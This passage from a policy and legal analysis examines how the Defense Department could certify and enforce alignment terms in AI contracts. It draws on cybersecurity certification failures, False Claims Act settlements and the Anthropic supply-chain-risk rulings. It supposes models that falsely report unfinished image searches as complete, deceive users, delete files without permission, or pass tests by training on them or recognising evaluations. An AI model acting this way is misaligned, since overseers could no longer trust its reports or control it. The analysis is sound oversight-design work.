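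DoD's own assessors made mistakes too. The auditors watched them assess three firms that wanted to become assessors, and concluded that two should have failed. One had set no time limit after which it would disable unused accounts. DoD's assessors had reasonably thought this gap didn't matter much because the firm had only two employees. None of these findings proves that any firm carried out a bad assessment. The more serious problem is that DoD had no process for checking the organization that authorized assessors, and planned to rely on an international accreditation standard instead.

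Conflicts of interest could be worse in AI. Only a few labs would need an alignment certificate for a frontier model, so losing one client could cost an evaluator a large share of its income. Evaluators also depend on labs for access to the model and its reasoning. A lab that disliked a report could offer less access next time, which would be harder to notice than firing the evaluator.

### When the buyer can't refuse

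Schoemaker preferred FedRAMP to CMMC partly because the government makes the final decision under FedRAMP. The GCC High case shows that this doesn't help much once the government depends on the product.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP received the product for review that April. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing how data moved through the service and where Microsoft encrypted it. By October 2023, its staff had spent 480 hours on the review and still didn't have the diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

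Agencies were allowed to use Microsoft's GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it. It had spread to other agencies and to defense contractors such as Boeing, and the Cyber AB keeps its own protected information in it. At a meeting in December 2023, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP. The department had built its systems around GCC High and couldn't easily stop using it.

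A new FedRAMP team tried again to review the package in 2024 but got through only two of its many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because refusing would have affected the agencies already using it. It attached conditions and a warning that the package carried unknown risks.

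Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible. Its representative John Bergin blamed the delay on FedRAMP's lack of a standard for the diagrams. But FedRAMP had sent Microsoft a template, and its reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. Bergin's complaint still matters for AI because DoD also has no agreed standard for a convincing safety argument. A lab could therefore spend years sending documents that officials find inadequate while the military keeps using its model.

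When a widely used model fails its first alignment test, DoD will be tempted to grant a waiver. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that frequent waivers could undermine CMMC's long-term viability and its aim of verifying what companies do. DoD would probably grant AI waivers most readily for the models used by the most units, so the rule would be weakest for the models whose failure could do the most damage.

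### Whether imperfect certification still helps

An unreliable certificate can still be useful. Suppose 40 of 100 suppliers meet a requirement, and assessors pass all 40 but also wrongly pass 30 of the other 60. A buyer who chose at random among the 70 certified suppliers would have a 57 percent chance of getting a compliant one, up from 40 percent without certification. If the 30 suppliers that failed the assessment then fixed their problems, 70 of the 100 would comply.

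Inspections do lead contractors to fix security problems. During the Inspector General's 2019 audit, one contractor set up multi-factor authentication, and another promised to do so by that June. A third cut the time before an idle computer locked from 60 minutes to 30, though the auditors had recommended 15. The contract clause already applied to all three, but they made or promised these changes only when audited.

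There is much less evidence that assessed contractors suffer fewer break-ins, and incident reports wouldn't be enough to show whether they do. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to DoD, but a company that doesn't monitor its network may report none because it fails to detect them. In the 2019 audit, three contractors did not properly generate and review records of activity on their systems. Certification could make such companies safer and still increase the number of incidents they report.

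Companies that volunteer for early certification may also have had better security already, so simply comparing them with other companies could overstate the program's benefit. A certified product can still fail. In 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole senior officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government service that FedRAMP had authorized. But one breach doesn't show whether authorized services are safer on average than unauthorized ones.

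Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports on a survey of 302 defense contractors. The average self-assessed score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 percent. CyberSheath, which published the study, sells help with compliance and benefits from such doubts.

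The researchers carried out the survey in May 2026, two months before DoD suspended the outside assessments, so the suspension can't explain the loss of confidence. Contractors may have been improving their security and examining it more honestly because they expected an outside assessment soon. They may also have been knowingly inflating their scores. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody checked the scores.

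Imperfect certification raises average quality only if good suppliers pass more often than bad ones. That is very likely in cybersecurity, where companies with working protections can more easily prove they have them, but less certain for AI. Suppose 40 of 100 models are well aligned and pass 90 percent of the time, while the makers of the other 60 train on the test and pass 95 percent of the time. Only about 39 percent of the certified models would be well aligned, slightly below the 40 percent DoD could expect from choosing at random. Evaluation awareness could have the same effect if the worse models were better at recognizing tests.

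### Checks that are harder to evade

Government reassessment exposed LOGZONE's score, so the strongest case is for retests that the supplier doesn't control. These retests also have to be frequent. If DoD rechecked 2 percent of suppliers each year, a supplier with a false score would have only about a 6 percent chance of being rechecked within three years. DoD may be unable to recheck the whole defense industry often enough, but it could retest every frontier model supplied by the eight companies in its classified AI agreements.

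DoD should run these retests without warning, through ordinary user accounts, on tasks the lab hasn't seen. The lab would then have little opportunity to substitute a special version of the model or train it on the questions. DoD would still need to check random samples of real work, in case the model detected the tests and behaved differently during them.

DoD should also choose and pay the assessors, perhaps from a fee on every vendor. Assessors would send their findings to DoD and the lab at the same time, and the contract would guarantee their access to the model. This would remove the main reason for private warnings like the ones FedRAMP received. It wouldn't guarantee that the assessors are competent, so DoD should test them too, for example by giving them a model it has trained to file false reports and seeing whether they notice.

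Continuous monitoring can catch changes between assessments, but only if someone reads the results. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on the condition that government oversight would continue. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees, who are focused on issuing new authorizations, and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. If an AI contract required a stream of logs, DoD would need money for staff to examine them.

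DoD can best protect its ability to refuse a model before it comes to depend on that model. It could limit the number of users until the model passes and put an expiry date on every waiver. It should also keep a second approved model ready, with tools and instructions already adapted to it. Analysts could then switch within days if the first model failed, and the official in charge would have a realistic alternative to signing another waiver.

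## What happens when a vendor breaks the terms

Suppose a retest shows that a lab's model reports unfinished image searches as complete far more often than its contract allows. DoD could refuse to accept the model or, more severely, bar the lab from new contracts. If the lab also lied about the model to get paid, the government could sue it for fraud.

### Remedies under a standard contract

The mildest remedy is to reject the delivery. Under the standard FAR terms for commercial products, DoD may test what a vendor delivers and require it to repair or replace anything that doesn't meet the contract, at no extra charge. If the vendor can't fix the problem, DoD can seek a lower price. DoD keeps these rights after accepting the product, but it must use them within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. If DoD kept full logs for a year and nobody read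 them, the vendor could argue that DoD should have found the false reports much earlier.

DoD can also withhold payment for work it hasn't accepted, but this only puts pressure on a vendor that is still waiting to be paid. If DoD paid for a year's access in advance, it has nothing left to withhold. Monthly payments, each due only after the vendor delivers its latest test report, would give DoD twelve chances a year to use this remedy.

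If the breach is serious, DoD can terminate the contract for cause. It then owes nothing for work it hasn't accepted, and it can claim damages. But if a court later finds that DoD had no good cause, the termination counts as one for the government's convenience, and DoD has to pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. An official who doubts the evidence may prefer to terminate for convenience from the start, which requires no proof of a breach but doesn't penalize the vendor.

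Officials also rate contractors' performance, and later buyers consult the ratings when they compare bids. A bad rating takes little effort to give and can hurt a vendor for years. However, it requires officials to criticize a product their own office chose, and it matters less when only a handful of labs can compete for the next contract.

Debarment, which is more severe, bars a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Agencies can also suspend a company while they investigate. Debarment is legally meant to protect the government rather than to punish, so a vendor that replaces the people responsible and fixes its procedures has a good chance of avoiding it. Existing contracts can continue, and an agency head can make exceptions for compelling reasons. A supply-chain risk designation also excludes a supplier, but on national security grounds that don't require a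 breach of contract.

If the vendor disputes a price reduction or a termination, the Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure. The contracting officer issues a written decision, which the vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or to the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The vendor must usually keep working in the meantime. Tillipman points out that relief usually comes late and as money. She is mainly concerned with vendors who want to stop DoD from misusing a model, but DoD would face similar delays in a dispute over a model that misbehaves.

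### Remedies under an Other Transaction

DoD's guide states that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to Other Transactions. According to Tillipman, the parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement, but nothing requires them to. They even need to negotiate the right to terminate if they want one.

Suppose a prototype OT requires a lab to report within seven days any case in which its model deceives a user, and the lab reports one six months late. The breach is clear, but if the agreement doesn't set out the consequences, DoD would have to persuade the lab to accept a penalty or go to court. If it went to court, it might first have to argue about which court can hear the case.

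An OT can also be stricter than a standard contract. For example, the parties could agree that an independent evaluator will decide within 14 days whether the model passed a test, and that the lab must restore the previous version if the model failed. This would be much faster than an appeal. But DoD's negotiators would have to think of such terms themselves, while their colleagues are eager to start using the model.

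### When a breach becomes fraud

The False Claims Act (FCA) applies whichever kind of agreement DoD uses. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or causes someone else to submit one. A claim is essentially a request for payment, so an invoice under an OT should count. A company that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

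Private citizens can bring False Claims Act cases on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department then decides whether to join. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

To win triple damages, the government or the whistleblower has to prove that the claim was false, that the company knew it was, that the falsehood was material (important to the decision to pay), and that it caused the government a loss.

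The FCA's rule against causing someone else's false claim is useful for AI because many models reach DoD through another company. Swiss Automation, which supplied metal parts to DoD's main contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 to settle allegations that it had failed to protect the drawings of those parts and had thereby caused false claims (Department of Justice, *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234 to Resolve Alleged False*). DoD can't directly enforce a flowed-down clause against a subcontractor, but a lab that gave Palantir a false test report could face a similar FCA case.

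The Supreme Court explained falsity and materiality in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, a case about a mental health clinic. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager on Medicaid, died in 2009 after treatment at the clinic, where some 23 employees lacked licenses for the work they did. The clinic had billed Medicaid with codes for services such as individual therapy. Justice Thomas (2016) wrote that a company can make a false claim by leaving something out, at least when the claim includes a specific statement about the goods or services and the omission makes that statement a misleading half-truth. The clinic's codes were misleading in this way because anyone reading them would assume that qualified staff had provided the therapy. The Court did not decide whether a bare request for payment also implies that the company has followed the rules.

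A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment. The government can't make every requirement material by labeling it a condition of payment, but a requirement can be material without that label. Thomas explained that a seller of guns knows it matters that they shoot, even if the government forgets to specify it.

Manatt's *False Claims Act* summarizes the Court's view that if the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of a violation, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The law firm Akin Gump goes further and argues that since *Escobar*, a case can succeed only if the falsehood actually affected the decision to pay. When *Escobar* returned to the lower courts, the complaint survived. According to a summary by Midpage, the family had argued that the government did not know of the violations when it paid the bills.

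DoD can weaken its own case against a vendor if it keeps paying because it depends on the model. Suppose officials learn in March that a lab has been skipping required tests but keep paying until December because their analysts need the model. The lab would cite nine months of full payments as evidence that the tests never mattered much to DoD. DoD could reply that it kept paying only while the lab fixed the problem, and the later payments would do less damage to a case about invoices from before March. Still, every waiver DoD grants would give the lab more evidence.

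The Supreme Court addressed the False Claims Act's knowledge requirement in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Whistleblowers accused two pharmacy companies of reporting their full retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" prices, although they ran discount programs. The companies argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Court unanimously held that knowledge depends on what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

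A company acts knowingly if it is aware that a claim is false, if it suspects as much and deliberately avoids checking, or if it consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false. A lab's internal messages could therefore decide a case. If its staff always understood "failure" to include false reports, its lawyers couldn't successfully defend it later with a narrower reading of the word. A lab that switched off its monitor before a test because it expected bad results might be guilty of deliberate ignorance.

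### What cybersecurity cases have cost suppliers

The Justice Department has used the FCA against contractors with poor cybersecurity since 2022, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* (Starks, 2026). The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company, is especially clear because the company's false statement was a number.

In January 2021, MORSE told DoD that it had scored 104 out of 110 for its security. In July 2022, an outside consultant told MORSE that the real score was −142. MORSE left the old score in DoD's database until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had sued it as a whistleblower, as Foley & Lardner (2025) report.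 MORSE settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000.

The government could easily show from the two scores that the reported one was false, and from the consultant's report that MORSE knew this, at least from July 2022. For the 18 months before that, it would have had to argue that MORSE was reckless in calculating such a high score. MORSE admitted the facts as part of the settlement.

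Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first FCA settlement over a contractor's failure to promptly update its score after an outside assessment. A lab would seriously risk the same trouble if it told DoD that its model files false reports in 0.5 percent of runs and left that figure in place after an outside evaluator measured 8 percent.

The table shows eight other settlements from 2025 and 2026.

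| Supplier | Announced | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defense work from 2015 to 2021 |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Cybersecurity failures in an Air Force contract |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Security flaws in genetic sequencing machines sold to agencies |
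| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | Poor protection of drawings of defense parts |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Missing security controls on two Navy contracts |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Networks that did not meet NIST SP 800-171 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Unsafe cloud storage and missing security plans |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | Cybersecurity failures in contracts with four agencies |

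Illumina's case is the closest to a misbehaving model, because the alleged flaws were in the product itself. Hogan Lovells reports that the government also accused the company of lacking systems to find and fix those flaws. According to Greenberg Traurig, the alleged sales ran from 2016 to 2023. A lab that sold a model with known behavioral problems and no process for finding more would be in a similar position if its contract or its statements to DoD covered those problems.

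A company can also have to pay for what a business did before the company bought it. Nightwing bought a cybersecurity business from Raytheon's parent company in 2024, and the Department of Justice says the alleged violations took place before the sale. ILC Dover's parent, Ingersoll Rand, told Starks that it discovered the problem after buying the company in June 2024 and had fixed it by that October. The government's allegations against ILC go back to 2018. If Ingersoll Rand's account is right, ILC could probably have complied years earlier, which suggests that the threat of an FCA case was not enough to make it comply.

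Insiders are the government's best source of cases. The whistleblower against ILC was its former director of cybersecurity, and a former employee sued Honeywell. Each received about 18 percent of the settlement in their case, as Berich did. At a lab, the equivalent would be a safety researcher who has seen test results that the company left out of its report. Fewer of these cases began in other ways. Government assessors discovered LOGZONE's failures. Aero Turbine reported itself, and it and Gallant received credit for that, according to the Department of Justice.

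Suppliers pay less in settlements than the law allows. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell sets the payment at 2.1 times the $972,628 in restitution, rather than the three times the law allows. Honeywell also paid $350,000 for the whistleblower's legal costs. The case settled almost four and a half years after the lawsuit was filed.

Nixon Peabody (2026) notes that Honeywell's alleged conduct came before any requirement to be CMMC certified. Contractors can also face a case without having suffered a cyberattack, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*.

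These settlements are limited evidence of how the law applies. No court ruled on whether any of these falsehoods was material under *Escobar*, and a company may settle to avoid years of legal costs even if it expects to win.

Cybersecurity is also a small part of FCA enforcement. The government won a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and over $5.7 billion of that involved health care. The four cybersecurity settlements from that year described here total about $24.6 million, less than half a percent of the $6.8 billion. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 FCA suits that year.

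Whistleblowers don't always need the Justice Department's help. Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* reports recoveries of $3.0 billion in whistleblower cases the government joined and $2.3 billion in cases it declined to join. A lab employee could therefore pursue a case that DoD would rather avoid. But the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss the suit, and it might do so if DoD argued the case would disrupt military operations.

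### Two clauses in court

Two hypothetical contracts cover the same model. In the first, the vendor states that "the model is aligned". In the second, it states that "the vendor ran test suite T on the delivered version and reported every failure". DoD later finds that the model files false reports in 6 percent of its searches. DoD also obtains the vendor's test logs, which list 40 failures, but the vendor reported only five.

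Under the first contract, the government would struggle to prove that the vendor's statement was false. Experts would disagree about whether a model that is truthful in 94 percent of searches is aligned, and the vendor would call its statement an opinion. *SuperValu* wouldn't help much, because the trial court in that case had already found the company's reported prices false, and the ambiguity of "usual and customary" mattered only to whether the company knew they were false. The ambiguity of "aligned" makes it unclear whether the vendor said anything false.

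The government would have a stronger case if it found a message in which an executive wrote that the model wasn't aligned and that DoD must not find out. Without such evidence, the vendor could say it honestly believed the model was aligned. It could also dispute materiality by quoting Hegseth's memo and arguing that if "imperfect alignment" was acceptable as a matter of policy, DoD would have paid anyway.

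The second statement is much easier to test. The logs show 40 failures and the report shows five, so the statement is false. The government would still have to show that the vendor knew it was false. If a software error dropped 35 results and nobody noticed, the vendor made an honest mistake, but if an employee deleted them after a meeting about the release date, the vendor probably knew.

Materiality would depend on what DoD had done with earlier reports. If officials had delayed payment when a report was late or incomplete, they could show that the reports mattered to them, but the vendor would have a good defense if they had filed every report unread. DoD should also require each invoice to name the model version and its test report, because the Court relied on that kind of specific statement in *Escobar*. An invoice for "AI services" might not be specific enough.

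The amount of damages would be uncertain even under the second clause. DoD received a model that worked most of the time, so a court might set the loss at only part of the price. The vendor would argue that the missing results barely reduced the model's value, and DoD would reply that it would never have bought a model with 40 known failures.

The second clause also has a large gap. A vendor that honestly reports all 40 failures has complied, and if DoD then pays for the model, the government can't claim fraud. The FCA therefore gives vendors a good reason to tell DoD about bad behavior but little reason to fix it. To get the model fixed, DoD has to reject it, withhold money or use another ordinary contract remedy.

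### Whether the penalties are large enough

A vendor that cares only about money will comply if

C < p × F + V

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the government detects and proves the breach, F is the penalty, and V is the value of the future business that the vendor puts at risk. V also depends on p, because DoD won't punish a breach it doesn't know about. If B is the vendor's expected profit from future DoD work and q is the chance that DoD stops buying after it detects a breach, then V = p × q × B.

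Suppose a vendor hid bad test results under a $200 million agreement that DoD has paid in full. Honest testing and the resulting repairs would have cost the vendor $10 million. A court would put DoD's loss at 10 percent of the price, or $20 million, so the vendor would settle for 2.1 times that, or $42 million. The vendor's future profit from DoD is worth $300 million. The multiple of 2.1 comes from Honeywell's settlement, and the other numbers are illustrative.

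| Situation | p | q | Expected penalty | Expected lost business | Total | Does the vendor comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD can switch to another vendor | 10% | 20% | $4.2 million | $6.0 million | $10.2 million | Barely |
| DoD depends on this vendor | 10% | 5% | $4.2 million | $1.5 million | $5.7 million | No |
| DoD depends on it but checks more often | 30% | 5% | $12.6 million | $4.5 million | $17.1 million | Yes |

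In the first situation, the threat of losing future work deters the vendor more than the penalty does. Once DoD depends on the vendor, that threat loses most of its effect. DoD can compensate by detecting more breaches, and a detection rate of about 18 percent would be enough in this example.

The result also depends on how a court values the loss. If the court found the model worthless, the loss would be $200 million and triple damages would be $600 million, so even a 10 percent chance of detection would cost the vendor $60 million on average. The ceiling of OpenAI's prototype agreement doesn't count toward the loss. DoD had committed only about $2.0 million to that agreement, so triple damages would be about $6 million.

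This calculation leaves out some things that make vendors more careful. A fraud case could scare off commercial customers, and the Honeywell agreement expressly leaves open criminal charges, debarment and the liability of individuals. Executives may fear a small chance of prosecution far more than its average cost would suggest, and many people at a lab don't want to deceive the military. The calculation also leaves out things that make vendors less careful. A penalty that arrives four years later deters less than an immediate one, and the manager who hid the results may have left by then. Nor does the calculation apply to vendors that break the terms by accident, because a bigger penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody knows they are making.

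### Harm that money can't repair

FCA damages depend on the government's financial loss. Suppose a model skips half of a set of satellite images but reports that it searched them all, and a missile then hits a building that the skipped images show is full of civilians. The vendor might owe three times the price of the defective search. The government could seek further compensation in other ways, but no payment would undo the strike. For uses like this, DoD has to prevent the failure, for instance by having a separate program confirm that the model opened every image before anyone acts on its report.

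Terminating a contract can prevent further harm only if the military can do without the vendor. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. The military reportedly also kept using Claude in operations in Iran while DoD was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Neither case involved a failed alignment test, but commanders who won't give up a model during a political dispute would probably also keep using one whose test report was incomplete.

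DoD is more likely to use remedies that let the people who need the model keep using it. A contract could reduce each monthly payment by a fixed percentage while a required test report is missing. It could also restrict the model to tasks that analysts double-check, until the model passes the required test. Reducing payments would also help the government in a later fraud case, because the vendor could no longer argue that DoD knew about the breach and paid in full.

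## When the government requires fewer restrictions on the model

DoD can use its purchasing power to remove a vendor's restrictions as well as to demand better behavior. In early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. This was the harshest step DoD has publicly taken against an American AI lab, and it did not follow a failed test.

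### The "any lawful use" term

In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth told DoD to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under this term, DoD can use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. He also told DoD to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, DoD would object to a model that refuses a lawful targeting request just as it would to a contract that forbids such use.

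The memo ranks slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment," which is more defensible than it sounds. No lab can deliver a perfectly aligned model, so a military that waited for one would never use AI, and its rivals might not wait. But the ranking sets no minimum standard for alignment. A model that files false reports in 0.1 percent of searches and one that does so in 20 percent are both imperfectly aligned. DoD could accept the memo's ranking and still refuse to buy the second model.

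The rest of the strategy leaves less room for testing. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, DoD wants new models within 30 days of their public release and plans to spend less time on evaluation and certification. A "barrier removal" team can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The team could therefore waive alignment tests to speed up a deployment if the tests existed only in DoD policy, but not if Congress had written them into law.

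The 180-day period ended on July 8, 2026. DoD had not released the term's wording when Inside Government Contracts described the memo early that year, and no standard DoD clause appears to have become public since. DoD may have obtained a similar term through individual agreements, because those it made with eight companies in May provide for "lawful operational use". The General Services Administration's draft clause would extend a similar term to civilian agencies.

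### The directive on autonomous weapons

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated June 5, 2026, directed DoD to speed up its AI purchasing. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and required DoD to review the directive every year. The 90 days ended on September 3.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A person could assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, as Basumallik and colleagues explain, citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. These details also matter to vendors because, as Tillipman notes, OpenAI's agreement refers to this kind of policy.

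Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it in operations. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defense act, DoD must notify the defense committees of a waiver in writing within 30 days and explain the reason. Basumallik and colleagues propose that DoD also report when it extends a waiver beyond its original period. Otherwise, a waiver could last for years without Congress looking at it again.

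The directive is a safeguard, but the executive branch wrote it and can change it. A contract that limits autonomous weapons by referring to the directive therefore depends on a text the buyer controls. The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defense act would both put requirements for autonomous weapons policy into law, which would make them harder to change. The House draft, for example, would require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force.

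### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

Anthropic's usage policy for DoD had always contained the two limits, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It was otherwise looser than the commercial policy and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how DoD used Claude. After 18 months of vetting, DoD had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in place.

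In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, DoD's general AI platform. DoD told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

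The January 3, 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made the relationship between Anthropic and DoD worse. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir afterward about Claude's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the DoD under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told DoD that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid, and the court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

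Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept DoD's term. If Anthropic refused, DoD would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security and using the Act implies that it is essential.

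Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for agencies such as DoD to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was being designated a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with it. Formal letters dated March 3 followed. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of an American company.

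Negotiations had not quite ended by March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Five days later, Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes and each had its own route for a challenge.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under that statute. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition, that DoD had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

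Much of the ruling depends on how Claude works. Once DoD or a contractor deploys a version of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new version, which DoD and the cloud providers test before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still argued that DoD couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that this argument was based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the government.

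The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because its definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail the September 25 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that DoD can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract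 term, not because it supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the act to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

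The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts disagreed about why the government acted, and each explanation fits some of the facts better. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why DoD stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every defense contractor from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

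On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a narrower threat. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

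### When a vendor's ability to fix its model counts as a risk

The appeals ruling creates a problem for alignment requirements. Suppose a contract gives a lab 60 days to fix a model that reports unfinished image searches as complete. The lab would usually do this by training a new version, but the majority treated the lab's ability to change the model through training as a possible means of manipulation.

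Under the ruling, the Secretary must still make a formal determination before treating a model update as a national security risk, and Anthropic's case also involved a rejected contract term and the executive's question about the raid. But every lab that retrains its models has the same kind of influence over them. If motive doesn't matter, good faith may not protect a lab from designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

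A safety fix can also look like a restriction. Suppose a lab discovers that its model sometimes deletes files without permission, and trains the next version to ask before any deletion. An officer whose overnight task stopped to wait for an answer might complain that the lab had kept the model from functioning. To avoid such complaints, a cautious lab might delay or weaken the fix.

DoD could reduce this risk by separating the power to train a model from the power to install it. The lab would train a corrected version and describe every intended change, including any new refusals. DoD would test that version, decide whether to install it, and keep the old one available. The lab could then correct the model without being able to change it in the middle of an operation.

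Anthropic's arrangement already worked much like this, and DoD designated the company anyway. The majority objected that DoD can't stay on an old version forever, and keeping the old version doesn't solve that problem. If version 5 skips fewer images than version 4 but refuses to search footage of Americans, DoD has to choose between better accuracy and fewer restrictions. A second vendor would help more, because DoD could switch to a different model instead of staying on an outdated one.

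The separation also makes monitoring harder. The version of Claude that DoD used had a safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. A lab in this position can't report failures that occur only in military use. If DoD wants to keep the lab out of its systems, it has to read the logs itself and send the lab enough detail to repair the model.

Congress could clarify the law by stating that a DoD-approved change made to meet a contract's alignment requirement is not manipulation under the 2018 act. A promise in the contract would offer less protection, since it might not bind a later Secretary who used the statute. The exception should also cover disclosures. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with DoD. A lab that worries about DoD's reaction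 may also be slower to warn it about a dangerous model.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with DoD hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. They had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that it was "rushed". OpenAI has published some of the wording but has not said what kind of contract it is. The published parts allow any lawful use and address surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and DoD policies.

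| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
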